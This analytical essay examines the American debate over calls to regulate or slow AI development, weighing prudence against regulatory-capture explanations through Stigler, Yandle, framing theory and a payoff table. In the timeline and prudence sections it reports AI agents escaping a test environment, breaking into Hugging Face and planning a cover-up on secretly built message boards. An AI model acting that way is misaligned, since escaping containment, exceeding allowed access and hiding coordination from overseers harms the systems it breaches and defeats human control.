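# Prudence or Protectionism: How Public Debate Explains Calls to Regulate or Slow AI

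## The dispute and the ideas it draws on

Since 2023, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have asked governments to regulate their industry, and some have recently asked for AI development to slow down. Many researchers and some politicians have made similar requests. The reasons for these requests are disputed, mostly in the United States. The prudence account is that people make them because they think AI is dangerous. The protectionism account is that the leading companies ask for regulation because it would hold back their competitors. The distraction account is that talk of catastrophe advertises the product and draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

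Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, drew all three explanations within five days. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI for the lead in the field. Amodei (2026) wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian states. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), the plan might require the US government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators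 too. Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Google's AI laboratory largely agreed, though Bond (2026) noted in *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* that they made no specific commitments.

Some politicians saw the essay as responsible. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership. Representative Ro Khanna wanted much more, including a ban on AI that improves itself. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the companies needed nobody's permission to slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that if they didn't do so on their own, the call would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Infobae's *Las cambiantes explicaciones sobre la IA del director ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026)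 treated Amodei's essays as a record of the changing ways Silicon Valley sells its product, and noted that Anthropic was preparing what might be the largest share offering in history. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it hardly mattered what the executives believed, because talk of existential risk let them avoid the harms people already knew about.

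Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. He expects readers who think Amodei is one of the good people in AI to see responsible leadership in it, and those who think he is a huckster to see more hucksterism. Karpf himself thinks that Amodei is sincere and that all of the essay's proposals benefit Anthropic. These views are compatible, since someone can be right about a danger and still profit from the rules meant to address it. The prudence account is mostly a claim about what people believe, while the protectionism account is largely a claim about what rules do.

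### The measures in dispute

"Regulation" covers at least six things that differ considerably in what they require, but people on all sides speak of it as if it were one.

The mildest measure is a disclosure duty, which requires a company to share information, such as by publishing its safety plans or reporting serious accidents to a public body. An outside audit goes further, because independent people check whether the company does what it has promised. Under pre-release approval, a model must pass a test or receive permission before the public can use it, much as a new drug must. Amodei asked for this kind of testing, with power to block a release, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Licensing applies to the company, which needs permission to do the work at all. A slowdown lowers the rate at which companies build more capable models, and a pause stops some part of that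 work, usually for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Amodei said explicitly that his "pacing" did not mean halting the training of models. Liability means that courts make a company pay for harm after the fact. Sacks prefers it to an approval process, and Khanna wants it too, with criminal penalties added.

Of these measures, licensing and pre-release approval best fit the charge of protectionism, since both require a new company to get official approval before it can sell to customers, and the expense of getting approval weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. Sacks has called pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that requiring certificates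 locks in the ranking of companies as it stands when the government adopts the requirement.

A disclosure duty is less useful for keeping rivals out, at least when it has a high coverage threshold, because new companies below the threshold are exempt. The coverage threshold is the amount of computing power, spending or revenue above which the rule applies. Audits fall somewhere in between, and a lot depends on who chooses the auditors and who pays them.

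Whether a slowdown protects a company from competition depends on who slows. A company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals, which is the opposite of protection, and Sacks was happy to recommend it. If the leading companies agree to slow together, they restrain competition whatever their motives. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. A pause on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, would bind the leading companies first, but it could also benefit them if it stopped others from overtaking them.

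### Regulatory capture and its two directions

President Trump dismissed the September call by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express column said that the economist George Stigler had dealt with this question fifty years earlier. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture.

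Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hinder substitutes for its product or fix prices. In return, the industry can offer politicians the votes and money they need. The public pays through higher prices but seldom resists, because each firm has a great deal at stake and each customer very little, often too little to make it worth finding out that the rule exists. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let a single new trunk carrier start up since the board's creation in 1938.

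Stigler qualified his claim with "as a rule." He accepted that some regulation plainly burdens an industry, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought such cases exceptional. His theory gives a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for a rule, but showing that a particular rule serves the company requires examining the rule itself.

Most of Stigler's cases concern rules that an industry wanted, but an industry can gain just as much when a rule never passes or is too weak to trouble it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture broadly enough to cover both, as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Capture can therefore produce rules that shut out competitors, or it can leave rules weakened or blocked to suit the industry. American commentators on AI usually mean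 the first kind. The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided rules.

An episode from August 2026 shows how awkward the term "capture" can be. A proposal was circulating for an industry body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, that would test AI models before release. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each telephoned the president to object that the body would entrench the top three laboratories, and their calls ended the proposal. This account comes from an opinion column and may be simplified. If it is accurate, someone could call the proposal an attempt at capture because it suited the companies already at the top of the market, but could just as fairly call its defeat capture because three very large companies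 had stopped a rule they disliked.

*Law Proofing the Future* lists reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI in particular: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms they regulate, and the concentration of resources in a few hands. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise turn for advice to those who have it, largely the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not be corrupt. It adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and other established professions, so AI companies would not be the only interested parties lobbying a central regulator.

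### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains little about people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, included them in his account of regulation in a 1983 article. His example was Sunday bans on alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists support these bans on religious and moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close legal shops one day a week. The two groups don't need to meet. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, while the bootleggers help less openly.

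The bootlegger profits only while the law stops legal sales and people keep drinking. A law that ended Sunday drinking would ruin him. The two groups can therefore want the same statute but disagree about its details and enforcement, and an observer may be able to tell from those details whom a rule serves.

Yandle's example leaves open whether the Baptists are right about drink, since bootleggers' support for a law restricting alcohol sales is no evidence that alcohol is harmless. The roles are also harder to assign in AI than in Yandle's story, because the head of an AI company may believe, like the Baptists, that regulation is needed and also stand to profit from it, like the bootleggers. Karpf sees Amodei in roughly this way.

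### Framing

Prudence, protectionism and distraction are explanations that may be true or false, but they are also frames. In "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm" (1993), the political scientist Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A commentator who presents the September call as protectionism can do all four. The problem is then a market controlled by a few companies, and the cause is lobbying by the leading ones. The judgement is that they are self-serving, and the remedy is to reject the rule. A commentator who presents the same call as prudence can define the problem as uncontrolled machines, blame a commercial race, judge racing to be reckless, and propose slowing down.

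Researchers distinguish two types of framing. In emphasis framing, speakers stress different considerations. Amodei gave an example in August 2026, during an argument with the investor Gavin Baker that The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported. Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with regulatory capture and so with the concentration of power, while many people elsewhere think it constrains corporations and benefits ordinary people. These are different claims about regulation, and both might be true of the same law.

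Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. The standard demonstration is a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 of them, 72 per cent of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. In the AI debate, The New Indian Express column mentions a survey median of a 15 per cent probability of catastrophe. A writer could, just as accurately, report an 85 per cent probability of no catastrophe.

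The difference affects how to judge a change of mind. If someone answers differently because "200 saved" has become "400 dead", they have learned nothing new, and the change looks like a mistake. But a person who becomes less supportive of a licensing bill after hearing that it would burden small companies may be responding sensibly to a consideration they had overlooked. Nearly all the framing in the dispute over AI regulation is emphasis framing, as in the second example.

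### An outline of events

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **May 16, 2023:** Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models.
- **May 30, 2023:** Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
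- **October 2023:** President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act entered into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits from the developers of the costliest models.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revoked Biden's order.
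- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an attempt at preemption, in which national law overrides or forbids state law.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, which obliges the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- **October 2025:** Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.
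- **December 2025:** Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a disclosure law akin to California's.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic called for companies to slow or suspend development, and the Trump administration asked them to submit new models voluntarily for approval.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for government help in pacing development, as AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) recounted.
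- **August 2026:** The proposal for an industry body to test models collapsed.
- **September 2026:** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Trump dismissed the call.
- **November 2026:** Amodei followed it with a second essay, whose five principles for legislation, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them, run from risk assessments to a speed limit on self-improving AI.

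## The case that regulating or slowing AI is prudent

People who want governments to regulate or slow AI because they think it dangerous disagree about how likely a disaster is and how far the rules should go. Most of them accept something like this argument:

1. AI could plausibly cause severe harm within a few years, through cyberattacks, biological weapons or machines that people can no longer control.
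2. Commercial competition pushes each company to develop models faster, and to put less effort into safety, than it would if it had no rivals.
3. No company can remove the danger by being careful on its own, because the others will carry on.
4. Laws take a long time to pass, and a law that follows a catastrophe cannot undo it.
5. So governments should impose binding rules on all the leading companies before the harm occurs.

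Someone can hold the first premise without expecting disaster. In January 2026 Amodei called disaster plausible but not inevitable and criticised both "doomerism" and complacency, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. By September he was more alarmed, because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement) and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Futrelle recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) that some 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part in the break-in and planned a cover-up on message boards they had secretly built.

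Amodei conceded that the break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can misbehave together on a large scale, but his prediction of catastrophe also depends on his forecast of how fast their abilities will grow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI. That gives the forecast some support, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

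Even some of Amodei's critics accept the premise about competition. Karpf thinks that a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei also describes an opposing force, which he calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He does not think this force is strong enough to make a law unnecessary, because a single company that ignored good practice could endanger the public.

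### Why a company might ask for a rule it will not adopt alone

Sacks pointed out that if Anthropic thinks the race is dangerous, it could slow down tomorrow without anyone's permission. The premise about acting alone is meant to answer this point, and an example with invented numbers makes the answer easier to check.

Suppose that companies A and B share a market worth 100, and that each can either slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both companies, so each company that races adds 20 to the expected losses of both. Subtracting those losses from the earnings gives these results:

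| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A does better by racing, whether B slows or races. If B slows, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and 0 by slowing. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 10, although each would have got 50 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

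Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 30 on any company that races. Racing against a company that slows then yields 30 instead of 60, which is worse than the 50 from slowing. Racing against a company that races yields minus 20, which is worse than the 0 from slowing, so both companies slow. Company A could therefore consistently refuse to slow alone, which would lower its payoff from 10 to 0, and lobby for the law, which would raise it from 10 to 50.

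The result depends on how much danger A thinks its own racing adds. In the example, A gains 30 in earnings from racing and loses 20 from the added risk. If it lost 40 from the added risk, A would do better to slow down whatever B did, even without a law. So the example excuses a company that warns of catastrophe and races anyway only if the company takes the danger seriously but thinks its own restraint would remove little of it, because a rival would soon build much the same model. Amodei has some grounds for thinking this, since he puts the American laboratories only a few months apart.

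The argument also assumes that the rule binds every company able to race and that someone can check compliance. If the law can't reach B, a fine on A forces A to slow alone, which leaves A with 0. The rivals that American law can't reach are mostly Chinese. Amodei thinks American laboratories are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of them, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead while the companies slow down. He also wants an agreement with China, but neither government welcomed the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

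The example also treats A and B as equals. In practice one company is usually ahead, and a rule that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most.

### What Amodei and the employees asked for

As recently as June 2025, Amodei wanted only a national transparency standard, under which developers of powerful models would publish how they test for and reduce risks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported his reasoning that companies already disclosed this information voluntarily but might lose the incentive to do so as their models grew more powerful.

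A year later, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had favoured it while nobody knew what form the risks would take, because a detailed law would probably have missed the most important ones. By June 2026 he considered the risks "clearly here", citing above all the threat to cybersecurity from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted independent testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release, and companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas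 went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

In July, employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so they were requesting the means to slow down more than a slowdown itself. On July 28, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list of signatories, which then had 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list is a poor guide to opinion across the industry because nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic, but it shows that people at rival companies, some very senior, wanted the same thing.

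In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei turned from the safety of finished products to the speed of development and what happens inside the companies. He proposed admitting evaluators who would examine how a company trains its models as well as the models themselves. He thought the most effective way to set the pace was to regulate every American frontier company, because regulation would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. But he expected legislation to be slow, so he wanted the companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Eleven weeks after the essay, there was still no new law, according to Ya Libnan's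 *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column.

In the second part, published on November 30, Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Under his proposal, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. A company could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An expert agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching safety improvements, though Amodei proposed no figures. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence that relied on standards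 agreed between companies and, as Diario TI noted, gave government no specific role.

In less than eighteen months, Amodei had gone from asking that companies publish their safety plans to asking that officials be able to stop them from training a model. He also said that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. He admitted that the 14-day wait was much shorter than the one he wanted the law to impose. A sincere company in A's position would behave this way, accepting a small disadvantage alone and a larger restriction if its rivals shared it, but a company that mainly wanted credit for caution might also choose 14 days.

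### Aircraft, medicines and banks

Amodei usually presents his proposals by comparing AI with products that governments already regulate. In June he compared it with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He used the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model for a regulator.

The comparison with aircraft makes mandatory testing seem ordinary, since few people think it extreme that an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, or that an official can ground it. But aviation regulators know fairly well what a safe aircraft looks like and how to test for it, and nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. In CFR's 2025 interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said of testing a model in advance that "there's no way to be sure", because its developers don't truly know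 what it can do until a million people are using it. A certificate would therefore give much less assurance of safety for a model than for an aircraft.

Aircraft also do most of their damage in service, whereas OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. The pre-release test Amodei wanted in June would have come too late to prevent the break-in. His November proposal deals with this by covering training and internal use, but that also makes it less like the aviation regulation that made the idea familiar.

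Drug makers have to show that a product is safe before selling it, and Amodei would put a similar burden on AI companies. But Amodei himself complains that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to approve drugs discovered with AI more quickly. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a process like that ended. Another difference favours regulation, because a medicine mainly endangers the patient, who can weigh the risk against the benefit, while an epidemic started with the help of AI would kill people who had never used it.

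Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a good objection to the voluntary scheme of September, but it is weaker against the November version, which would make the evaluators compulsory and let regulators stop a company's work. Limited access is also a problem. Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

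In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and that governments might then need harsher measures than testing.

### The testimony of people who resigned

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a long explanation on X. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI and had signed the July letter, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and did not resign, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Within days two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced they were leaving for METR and gave similar warnings, according to Futrelle.

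A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's essay, because the person who resigns gives something up. It is weaker evidence of danger than of sincerity. Unlike outsiders, Coxon knew what two of the leading laboratories were building and how carefully, but working in a laboratory gives nobody reliable knowledge of what AI will do in ten years. People who resign in protest are also likely to be among the most worried in their companies, and colleagues who think the danger is small have little reason to say so publicly. Ya Libnan carried a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. That suggests the worry extends well beyond those who left, although "many" could mean almost any number.

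### Supporters outside the companies

Many people with no stake in a leading company accept the argument. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most cited researchers in AI, signed both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, wants aggressive regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency that would require safety testing and promote competition, which is not a plan to protect the largest firms. They point out that the government already intervenes without a proper law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

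Members of both parties in Congress have produced bills to regulate AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced. The bill would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* names the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among those leading the push for action, which polls suggest most voters in both parties would support.

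Many supporters of regulating or slowing AI think the companies' proposals are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where a sensible driver brakes instead of merely easing off the accelerator. The comparison assumes that there is a cliff and that it is close, which sceptics deny. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models case by case when nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams'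 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might get ahead, the world would lose the benefits of AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everyone, including China. The question is fair because such a pause would remove the worry about rivals, leaving only the other two reasons. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't.

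### The objection that the danger is unproven

Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A more careful objection is that nobody has shown that catastrophe is likely, while the harms of slowing AI are much easier to foresee. Amodei's own essays give this objection some support. He writes that he wants fast progress partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a delay of a year or two would also cause deaths.

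The pause proposed in 2023 made little sense to Amodei because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are good enough subjects that researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. A supporter of the 2023 letter might answer that governments could have spent the three years since preparing the laws he now wants passed quickly.

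The usual reply to the objection is that people insure against disasters they don't expect. Amodei, quoted in Lawfare, says that forecasts are always uncertain but people must still plan as well as they can. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 has an expected cost of 100, so it is worth spending 50 to remove the risk. The same arithmetic would justify expensive precautions against any disaster, however fanciful, if someone imagined it as large enough, so the reply works only if there is some evidence that the probability isn't negligible. The Hugging Face break-in is such evidence. So is the recent discovery by unreleased Claude models of a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though that attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

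More restrictive measures need stronger evidence. Even someone who thinks the danger is unlikely has reason to support audits and embedded evaluators, because they sacrifice little compared with a ban and would help settle whether the danger is real. Amodei has said that the search for evidence must be honest enough that it could also find a lack of danger. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up all the technology's benefits, so supporters of a ban need much stronger grounds for thinking that nobody will find a safe way to build it.

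## The case that AI regulation protects the leading companies

People who think the danger is unproven still have to explain why the companies that build AI keep asking for rules against it. The protectionism account says that they want a commercial advantage. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. The rules that the leading companies ask for would help those companies against their rivals.
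2. The companies support the rules because of that advantage, whatever they say about danger.
3. The rules would do the public too little good to justify the loss of competition.
4. So governments should reject the rules.

Each of the three premises can be true when the others are false. A car maker with unusually good brakes might campaign for a strict braking standard because its engineers have studied fatal crashes. The standard would hurt its rivals, but the company is sincere and the standard may save many lives. Another company might campaign for a rule purely for profit but not profit from it, perhaps because the new regulator spends most of its time on the largest firm. A rule can also be useless without anyone gaining from it or expecting to.

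The conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about motives. A rule that damages competition and does little good is a bad rule whatever its supporters' motives, and people seeking profit may still support a rule worth having, such as one that prevents an epidemic. Motives matter mainly as evidence. If companies cite danger when their real reason is commercial, their warnings are worth little, and anyone who relied on those warnings has less reason to expect the rules to do good. This wouldn't affect warnings from people with no stake in a leading company, such as Bengio.

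### From Andreessen to the "DMV for AI"

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) backs technology start-ups, made this argument in a June 2023 essay. The Decoder quoted him as wanting large companies to be free to build AI as aggressively as they liked, but not to use "incorrect claims of AI risk" to form a government-protected cartel. In a podcast that Fortune (2023) covered the following month, he explained the argument using Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, with Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing laws. In AI, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that shut out competitors.

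In his version of the argument, Andreessen accepts that many people who want regulation are sincere. But his case also depends on them being wrong about the danger, and Yandle's theory can't show that they are.

Bill Gurley, another investor, said in September 2023 that the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open-source AI "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat", according to Fortune (2023). In this debate, open-source AI mostly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Altman had told lawmakers in May that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things". Fortune also quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models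 closed. He was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work secret, not why it wanted regulation.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, went further than Andreessen in October 2023. Business Insider reported his claim that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Andreessen had accused his "bootleggers" only of exploiting other people's fear. Ng's accusation is harder to believe, because researchers were publishing warnings about extinction before OpenAI existed. Ng also told the same interviewer that requiring licences for AI was a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, though he favoured "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

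In the same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who were lobbying for a ban on open research. His argument follows the bootleggers and Baptists pattern, in which sincere campaigners help those who stand to profit from regulation. LeCun expected that if regulation destroyed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and watches.

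LeCun also offered a different explanation in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that thought only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. This explanation doesn't involve bad faith, since an arrogant executive may believe his own warnings. LeCun's employer, Meta, had an interest too, because its strategy relied on openly released models. LeCun has kept to his position. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of a speech LeCun gave at a United Nations event and took him to be warning that exaggerated fears could lead to regulation that destroys open-source alternatives.

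David Sacks was the first senior official to direct this charge at one company, Anthropic. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond any evidence and must have an agenda. That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, quoted by 404 Media, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as saying that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging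 the startup ecosystem".

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He discussed the company's relations with the White House but did not address Sacks's claim about start-ups. Amodei also published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

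Amodei answered the point about start-ups more fully in his August 2026 exchange with Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He mentioned the exemptions for smaller companies in the California bills, and said the tests Anthropic had advocated in Washington were stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

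Sacks made his "DMV for AI" remark the same month, about the proposed industry body that would test models before release. He said that Amodei and Hassabis were behind it and that calling it self-regulating was "a total fig leaf" for a new government agency. Freedom Bunker quotes him predicting that models would queue for testing, that China would win as a result, and that the arrangement would become "pure regulatory capture". Delay and capture are separate complaints, because a queue also slows the leading companies and protects them only if it hurts newcomers more. That could happen if an established company kept selling its approved models while a newcomer awaiting its first approval earned nothing.

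### Sacks's challenge to slow down without permission

Sacks answered Amodei's call for a slowdown on September 13, the day after it appeared. The post, which Townhall reproduced nearly in full, contains an argument in roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable AI, and by their own account AI's help in building its successors is widening their lead.
2. Companies that set the pace can slow it whenever they like.
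3. So they need no antitrust waiver, no approval process, and no evaluators to police competitors who are behind them anyway.
4. Legal liability and their own customers already give them selfish reasons to be careful.
5. If they won't slow down until they get the regulation they prefer, they are after regulatory capture.

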